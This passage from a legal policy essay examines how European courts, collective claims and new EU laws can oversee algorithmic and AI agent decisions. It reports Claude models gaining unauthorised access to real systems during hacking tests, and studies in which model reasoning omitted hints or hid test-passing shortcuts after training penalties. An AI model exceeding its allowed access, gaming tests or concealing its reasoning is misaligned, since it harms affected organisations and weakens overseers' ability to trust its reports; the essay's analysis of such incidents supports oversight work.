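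Organisations publicise their victories, so the table probably overstates their share of successful claims. It may also make operators look more obstructive than they are, because a company that answers an access request properly gives nobody a reason to sue. Settlements are missing too, including about a hundred in the Dutch childcare cases. The patterns above therefore describe what happens once a dispute becomes prominent. They can't show how often deployed systems break the law or how often people obtain a remedy.

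### The burden on individuals

Before the GDPR applied, Edwards and Veale (2017) warned in *Enslaving the Algorithm* that individual privacy rights had historically placed an unreasonable burden on the average person. They thought providing meaningful information about algorithms was more feasible than people commonly assumed, but they worried about a "transparency fallacy", in which the information gives people only the illusion of a remedy.

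Someone who has just lost a benefit or an income has less time and money than most people to request an explanation, assess it and perhaps sue. Their data may also be unusual, and simplified explanations of a model tend to be most accurate for typical cases.

The evidence largely supports Edwards and Veale. CK won in 2019 and was still in court five years later. Legal and computing researchers obtained something useful from only one of 14 requests, so a benefit claimant acting alone will probably not do better.

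But individual rights become much more useful when people pool the results. Binns, Stein and colleagues (2025) worked with British Uber drivers and union organisers to analyse 1.5 million trips by 258 drivers. They found that after Uber introduced dynamic pricing, pay fell, Uber's share rose and drivers spent more time waiting for jobs. In Austria, noyb says it collected more than 28,000 credit scores from 2,400 people and is evaluating them with a professor of financial mathematics (*CRIF case shows*). It also says that the credit bureau CRIF bases its score primarily on address, gender and age for 90 per cent of those affected (*Secret scoring join CRIF class action now*), a pattern that one person could hardly have discovered from a single score.

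Later writers have shifted their focus from helping individuals to acting for groups. In *Towards Collective Redress for Data Harms under the GDPR*, Episcopo, van Duin and Jonkers argue that large technology companies' breaches often arise from their business models and therefore require collective remedies. They think EU law already provides for these, but claimants have not made full use of it. Edwards and Veale had likewise called for agencies that act on users' behalf.

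### What collective claims have achieved

Organisations often use Article 80 of the GDPR, which lets them act for individuals, to bring complaints to regulators. By January 2025, noyb's website listed more than 800 GDPR complaints it had brought or supported since 2018 (Mondaq, 2025). The Belgian authority dismissed one because noyb, not the individual, was clearly driving it, but the EDPB overruled the authority in a decision published in July 2026 (McCann FitzGerald, *EDPB Decision Opens Floodgates to Activist Driven Complaints*).

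The EU's Representative Actions Directive of 2020 also lets approved organisations go to court to seek injunctions and compensation for groups of consumers, including for breaches of the GDPR. By September 2026 every member state except Spain had put it into national law, according to *From collective harm to redress* (2026), a newsletter from the European consumer organisation BEUC. Luxembourg has given its data protection authority the power to bring such actions (CNPD (2026)).

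The directive protects consumers against businesses, so it could help people with poor credit scores, but not welfare recipients in disputes with the state, and probably not drivers or riders in disputes about their work. It matters most where national law is narrow. Austria's version of Article 80 does not let associations claim damages on people's behalf, even when those people authorise it (*Applied country report Austria 2024* (2024)). noyb, now an approved organisation, sought an injunction against CRIF in June 2026 and is preparing a damages claim. In separate cases, Austria's Supreme Court has since ruled that CRIF's collection of data from address publishers is unlawful (noyb's *Supreme Court* (2026)).

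The Netherlands has published the most useful figures. Since 2020, a law known as WAMCA has let organisations claim damages for a whole group, including Dutch residents who do not opt out. *Five years of WAMCA*, an official evaluation (Rijnhout, Arons and colleagues, 2025), counted 95 collective actions on all subjects up to April 2025. No court had yet determined collective damages in any of them.

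Non-commercial actions that did not seek damages went better than ordinary actions. Courts had admitted 25 of them, compared with 10 ordinary actions, and 55 per cent had finished, compared with 21 per cent. In the table, too, organisations obtained declarations and prohibitions more easily than money for the people affected.

BEUC notes that a Dutch court of first instance takes 554 days on average just to decide whether a collective action can proceed. It also cites research that found 16 collective GDPR actions in the Netherlands between 2020 and July 2026, claiming more than €80 billion in total. Claimants in such cases struggle to prove compensable damage for a whole group, especially if the harm is a loss of control over data or a fear of misuse.

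An organisation must also show that the group supports it. In July 2026 the Dutch Supreme Court held that an appeal court had set the threshold for this support too low for a foundation suing Oracle and Salesforce on behalf of about ten million internet users. The foundation had relied partly on anonymous "likes" on a website. The Court of Justice has yet to answer a Rotterdam court's questions about what Article 80 requires of such organisations (Official Journal of the European Union's *Request for a preliminary ruling from the Rechtbank Rotterdam* (2025)).

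Collective claims therefore address part of Edwards and Veale's criticism by moving the work from individuals to organisations with lawyers and analysts. But those organisations need money, and individuals may wait years for compensation. Rijnhout and colleagues did not measure the costs and recommend a separate study of them. A commercial funder, Innsworth Capital, is financing the drivers' collective claim against Uber, according to Litigation Finance Insider.

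That claim will test how the Dutch system handles an algorithm. The foundation behind it sent Uber a formal letter in November 2025 (ETUC's *Court case against Uber for unfair pay set by AI algorithm* (2025)) and announced the court action in early September 2026. Uber rejects the allegations (MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm for drivers* (2026)). If the decision on admissibility takes the average 554 days, the judges will not consider the pay algorithm until about March 2028, more than seven years after the earliest rides in the claim.

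## How far litigation can oversee more capable systems

Uber may have changed its pay algorithm many times before Dutch judges consider it in 2028. Developers replace language models even faster. Companies increasingly use these models as agents, which carry out a task over many steps by searching the web, running programs and sending messages. Several agents can also work together and pass results to one another. None of the judgments above concerns such an agent, but they show what court oversight has depended on.

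### Seven conditions

The earlier cases suggest seven conditions. Claimants or judges ran into difficulty when one of them was missing.

| Condition | A case in which it was missing or weak |
|---|---|
| Someone knows they were affected | Two writers could not show that SyRI had processed their data, so they lacked standing |
| There is an identifiable decision | An Austrian court had not found that a mail-order company took any particular decision about its customer |
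| An intelligible account of the decision exists | A credit bureau told CK only that it gave some of her data "equal weighting" |
| The system stays the same long enough for a court to judge it | CNAF replaced its model while the case was pending |
| A court can repair the harm | Dutch parents received compensation years after the tax authority had put them in debt |
| The defendant is within reach | Uber let its penalty payments mount up instead of explaining two fraud flags |
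| The judge can assess the evidence | A court accepted Uber's account of its risk team because the drivers could not contradict it |

A claimant can sometimes win without knowing whom a system scored or how. The SyRI coalition did so by challenging the legislation that authorised the system. A private company's agents usually have no legislation of their own to challenge.

An invented case helps test the conditions. A property company in Cologne uses a team of four agents to find a tenant for a flat. One reads the 60 applications, another looks up the applicants online, a third ranks them and a fourth invites the top 20 to a viewing. The second agent finds a news story about a man who owed rent and has the same name as Omar, one of the applicants. It writes "possible arrears" in Omar's file, and the third agent ranks him 41st. Omar and the 39 others who were not invited hear nothing.

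### Who notices, and what they can challenge

Omar will probably assume that other applicants earned more. If he made an access request under the GDPR, the company would have to give him the note about arrears, since it is personal data about him. But he has no particular reason to ask, and if he did, the company might overlook a line in an agent's working notes.

Some real incidents were even harder for outsiders to notice. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, reported in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) that its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems four times during tests of hacking ability. Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of what its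 models had done. That search missed a set of transcripts, and the company discovered the fourth incident only in August 2026, about seven months after it happened. It has notified everyone affected.

An organisation that receives such a notice can take it to a lawyer, but the organisation depends on the developer to look for the incident, find it and report it. Anthropic came across the overlooked transcripts while assembling material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, so outside scrutiny contributed to the discovery. Potential claimants need reliable information about what people have observed AI systems do, which Painter (2026), METR's president, called critical for policymakers in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*.

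The law can attribute a decision to a company however many agents contributed to it, so the requirement of an identifiable decision is a smaller obstacle than it seems. None of the four agents in Cologne decided to reject Omar, but the company chose whom to invite, and the law can treat that choice as the company's, just as it would if four employees had handled the file. Judges have already reasoned similarly about Uber's pricing and SCHUFA's credit scores.

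The obstacle is more serious when an agent's work does not concern anyone in particular. If an agent writes faulty software and criminals later use the fault to steal patients' records from a hospital, the patients can identify the theft, but they would have to trace it back through many parties to a few lines of code.

### Do a model's stated reasons match what drove its output?

Agents leave a much fuller record of their work than credit-scoring systems do. Many models write out intermediate reasoning before they act, and the operator can store it. If the ranking agent wrote that it was placing Omar below applicants with clean records, his lawyer would have a readable explanation. A court can rely on that explanation only if it is faithful, meaning that the stated reasons are the ones that produced the output.

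Researchers can test whether a model's stated reasoning reveals what influenced its answer by changing the input and checking whether the reasoning mentions the change. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. Newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are dated, but the method still works.

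More recent evidence suggests that a developer can make reasoning less faithful by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Dragan and Popa of Google described a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts had mistakenly applied to a model's written reasoning. A shortcut here means earning a high grade without doing the task properly, for instance by writing code that passes the tests but does not solve the problem. The figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training:

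- words associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning
- features associated with shortcuts became 26 per cent more frequent in the solutions
- the share of shortcuts that the reasoning did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent

The reasoning left out 112 of every 1,000 shortcuts at the start and 364 at the end. In a comparable run without visible reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. Google cites this as an example of why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

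The run was small and not part of any released model, and Google measured shortcuts indirectly. Even at the end, the reasoning still mentioned nearly two thirds of them, so a court should not dismiss such records. If an agent wrote down an unlawful reason, that is fairly strong evidence against the operator. A record that contains only respectable reasons proves much less, particularly if the judge does not know how the developer trained the model.

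Courts may not know how reliable a model's reasoning is until well after the model is released. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro had an unusually strong ability to control what appears in its written reasoning, which went unnoticed at first because the test for it did not exist yet. Some reasoning may never appear as text. According to press reports quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI's Astra model was to use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it work outside the usual sequence of reasoning steps.

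Courts reviewing human decisions have never had access to the official's real thoughts either. When a public body must give reasons, the judge mainly checks whether those reasons can justify the decision, and the same check works if a model drafted them. That is enough for a benefits refusal, where the authority has to stand by what it wrote, but not for discrimination, because a landlord who rejects tenants for their ethnic origin acts unlawfully however sensible the written reasons are.

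For such cases, a controlled rerun is better evidence than anything the model wrote. An expert could run Omar's application 100 times as it was and 100 times without the note about arrears. Suppose he reaches the top 20 in 12 runs with the note and 71 without it. The note then lowered his chance of an invitation by 59 percentage points. The judge would still have to decide what a lost chance is worth. French law compensates for lost chances, while German law generally requires proof that the error caused the loss. The rerun is possible only if someone kept the original models, instructions and search results.

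### Models replaced within months

That last requirement may be the hardest to meet. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, Carbon at the end of that month, Hydrogen on 12 November and Neon on 18 November, according to APPSO's *给Gemini道歉，请自觉排队* (2026). An operator can switch to a new model in an afternoon, although the old one is not immediately removed. Campact's injunction against xAI took seven weeks, longer than Google took to introduce all four models.

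Judges can partly address this by writing orders that cover conduct instead of a particular model version. The Hamburg ban covers a statement by Grok regardless of which model produces it, and the French claimants challenged the practice of scoring, which continued after the model they sued over was no longer in use. An order forbidding the Cologne company to use unverified web reports about applicants would likewise still apply after any upgrade.

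Orders about conduct apply only to the future. To find out what happened to Omar, the court needs the old system, and the property company may not have it. The company rents access to a model that runs on the developer's computers, so only the developer can preserve the model's weights. Omar's lawyer would have to ask the developer early to preserve them, and the developer may not be a party to the case.

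The AI Act, the EU's regulation on AI systems, will help a little by requiring operators of systems it classifies as high-risk to keep the automatic logs they control for at least six months. That might be long enough for an urgent court application, but the period would have expired long before the deactivated Uber drivers won their appeal.

### Harm that a judgment comes too late to repair

If Omar wins, the flat will still have another tenant, but a court could award him money or make the company consider him for the next flat. Either would be a poor remedy, though a recognisable one. No comparable remedy exists when an agent publishes stolen medical records, and such a remedy would be meaningless after an accident that killed many people.

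Judges can forbid something before it causes harm, and they already do so on modest evidence. The Palermo judge accepted a concrete potential for discrimination without any identified victim. The Dutch Supreme Court went much further in 2019, in a case brought by the environmental foundation Urgenda. It upheld an order that the State cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, because climate change threatened people's lives and homes. The harm was largely in the future, its details were uncertain, and the Netherlands was only partly responsible for it.

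Urgenda could rely on decades of published climate science that the State accepted. No equivalent exists for the risks of advanced AI, and well-informed parties disagree even about a single company's models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A judge deciding whether such a model posed an imminent danger would find support for either answer.

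Preventive injunctions are more promising against a specific, known fault. The same outside partner had built all four of the tests in which Claude broke into real systems. An affected organisation could have asked a court to bar Anthropic from running any more such tests until someone had verified that they were cut off from the internet. A judge would not need to decide how risky AI is in general to grant that request. But an injunction can prevent a second incident only if someone learns of the first in time to seek one.

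### Defendants in several countries

Omar can easily sue the property company, but the agent software may come from a firm in Dublin and the model from a developer in California, and each can blame the others. European courts are fairly willing to hear claims against foreign companies that serve people in their country, as the Hamburg court did with xAI. Enforcing a judgment is harder if the company has no European assets, and Uber's conduct in Amsterdam suggests that even a company with its European headquarters in the city may be slow to comply.

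If anyone can download a model's weights, a user can run the model on a private computer, and a judgment against the developer would not apply to those copies. Whoever runs a copy remains liable for what they do with it, but the claimant has to find out who they are.

### What judges and embedded evaluators can see

A judge in Omar's case would see what the parties submit. By contrast, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. The company said it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or useful to malicious actors. Evaluators are supposed to examine the unpublished information and share reasoned conclusions with the public. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received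 company equipment, workspace and internal tools.

| | A European court | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| How the examination starts | A claimant sues | The company agrees to it |
| What it covers | Evidence relevant to one claim | The company's models and risk assessments |
| Technical knowledge | Usually borrowed from experts | In the team |
| Who decides what stays secret | The judge | The company, within agreed categories |
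| Result | A binding order | A published assessment |

METR has already found things that a court would probably have missed. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and agreed with its conclusion, but judged the evidence inadequate and noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as negative. Access to confidential versions also matters. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and added that the company plausibly exceeded it.

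The depth of access varies. For the *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes of METR relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to make redactions and to veto publication, but did neither. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was indeed low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, so a judge with only the public version would have had a more favourable picture.

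METR staff spent over eleven weeks at Anthropic and held about fifteen interviews for a later assessment of how far AI was accelerating the company's own research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had secured in advance the right to disclose this, which is a valuable safeguard because readers at least know that evidence is missing.

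Readers still cannot check METR's reasoning. In November 2026, a committee of the UK House of Commons asked Anthropic for the unredacted report. Pip White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, but accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Liam Byrne (2026), asked the same day for a confidential copy by 11 December, in a reply with the same title.

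A court with jurisdiction could order a closed inspection of material central to a claim and penalise refusal. Evaluators have no such power, so a company can decline to involve them. In September 2026 Anthropic did not submit its latest model for testing to a leading British AI safety institute, as Ruberry (2026) reports in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*.

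Courts and evaluators would be more useful with each other's help. An evaluator's published finding can give a claimant the first facts for a case, and a judge can demand the evidence that the evaluator had to leave out. But the claimant still needs a legal claim. METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before. That pace concerns everyone but violates no particular person's rights, so no court is likely to examine the estimate.

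### Experts and AI tools

Judges can appoint their own experts, as the Vienna court did in CK's case. The expert can examine confidential files in a closed inspection and report only what the parties need to know. This answers much of the complaint that judges lack technical training. It is harder to find experts who understand a model released last month and do not work for its developer. Even METR's specialists are having difficulty measuring what models can do. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report that the skills models need for AI research are advancing quickly and becoming more difficult to measure.

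The cost can also be out of proportion to the claim. METR's work at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, which is roughly 1,100 hours, or €165,000 at an assumed rate of €150 an hour. A court could not justify that for a €10 phone contract, though it might for a collective action. Omar's case would need far less, because his expert would only have to rerun one selection. According to EconoTimes, Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, warned that testing the model alone can miss the effect of the software around it. The expert would therefore have to rerun that selection with the whole system of agents, including the web search that found the wrong man.

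AI tools can speed up the reading of disclosed files. After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic extended its search to about 481 million transcripts. A simple scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, more than any team of lawyers could read, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. With these tools, a claimant who receives a huge, disorganised set of files could find the relevant pages in days, which would weaken the old tactic of overwhelming opponents with documents.

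A court should still test the tool before relying on it. An expert could hide 50 known examples among the records, and if the tool finds only 40, it may be missing about a fifth of the real ones as well. This check would not have prevented Anthropic's first mistake, because that search left out some of the relevant transcripts, so somebody other than the operator has to confirm which records exist. Ideally, the tool would also come from another developer, since Claude was reviewing the conduct of Claude models.

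### When a government invokes security

Judges are more hesitant to weigh technical evidence when a government invokes national security. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explained in November 2026 that the majority had accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, although Anthropic had asked the full court to rehear the case.

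The California court had to decide whether the government was punishing speech, which judges do regularly. The appeals court had to consider how a developer might interfere with a model in military use, and the majority trusted the government's answer. European judges are not always so deferential, and Spain's Supreme Court refused to accept a general warning about hackers as a reason to keep BOSCO's code secret. But BOSCO calculates electricity discounts, and a European government would have a stronger case for secrecy about a model that its armed forces use.

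### What newer European law adds

Some of the evidence problems should shrink from 9 December 2026, the deadline for EU countries to apply the new product liability directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). It makes manufacturers liable for defective products without proof of fault, and it expressly covers software. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, an injured person can sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative in the EU.

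In an invented example, Ruth uses an agent to manage her medication. It tells her to take a double dose, and she spends a week in hospital. She has the message and the hospital's records, which should make her claim "plausible", the standard for a disclosure order according to Mondaq. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose its logs and test results in an understandable form, with protection for trade secrets. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the agent was defective. If it complies but the material is too complex for Ruth to prove her case, the court presumes a defect once she shows that one was likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

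This presumption puts into legislation what the Bologna judge did when Deliveroo would not explain its ranking. It is also quick, and it works even if no expert can understand the model. However, a manufacturer can choose to lose a case rather than disclose its files. Ruth would then be compensated, but nobody would learn why the agent doubled the dose.

The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses, and that JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear such losses. Omar would get nothing under the directive. The organisations whose systems Claude entered would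 also get nothing, because only individuals can claim and the models were still being tested.

The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after 9 December. Developers replace models so quickly that most agents in use could be covered within a year or two, while older cars and washing machines would remain under the old law for many years.

A second proposal, the AI liability directive, would have filled some of the gaps for claims based on fault. The European Commission proposed it in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a defendant's fault had caused the harmful output. Claims could have included financial loss and discrimination where national law compensated for them. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) describes renewed debate about the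 gaps left by the withdrawal and about harm that agents cause during testing. No new law is in place, and members of the European Parliament were split in late October 2026 over whether to bring liability rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a new right to an explanation. It applies when an operator bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The operator must then explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The high-risk list includes many systems used for credit scoring, public benefits and the management of workers.

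The article closes one gap in the GDPR by also covering decisions that are not solely automated. If it already applied, the Uber driver who was denied an explanation because he had been interviewed could use it in a similar dispute today. But programs that only execute rules written by people, such as BOSCO, probably do not count as AI systems under the Act. The list also omits private landlords' choice of tenants, so Omar would have to rely on the GDPR.

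It is unclear when the Article 86 right begins. A 2026 amendment postponed the main duties for the listed high-risk systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. A claimant could argue that the right already exists, because Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties and most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026. An operator would reply that no system legally counts as high-risk until the postponed classification rules apply. A cautious claimant would also invoke the GDPR.

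The GDPR may change in ways that help operators. The Commission's November 2025 proposal would rewrite Article 22 as a list of circumstances in which solely automated decisions are allowed, and would specify that such a decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have taken it. That wording would be useful to Uber against the drivers' collective claim. Another proposed change would let companies refuse access requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. Ola made a similar argument in Amsterdam and lost. Until EU governments and the European Parliament agree on a final text, drivers can keep requesting their data on the terms the court accepted.
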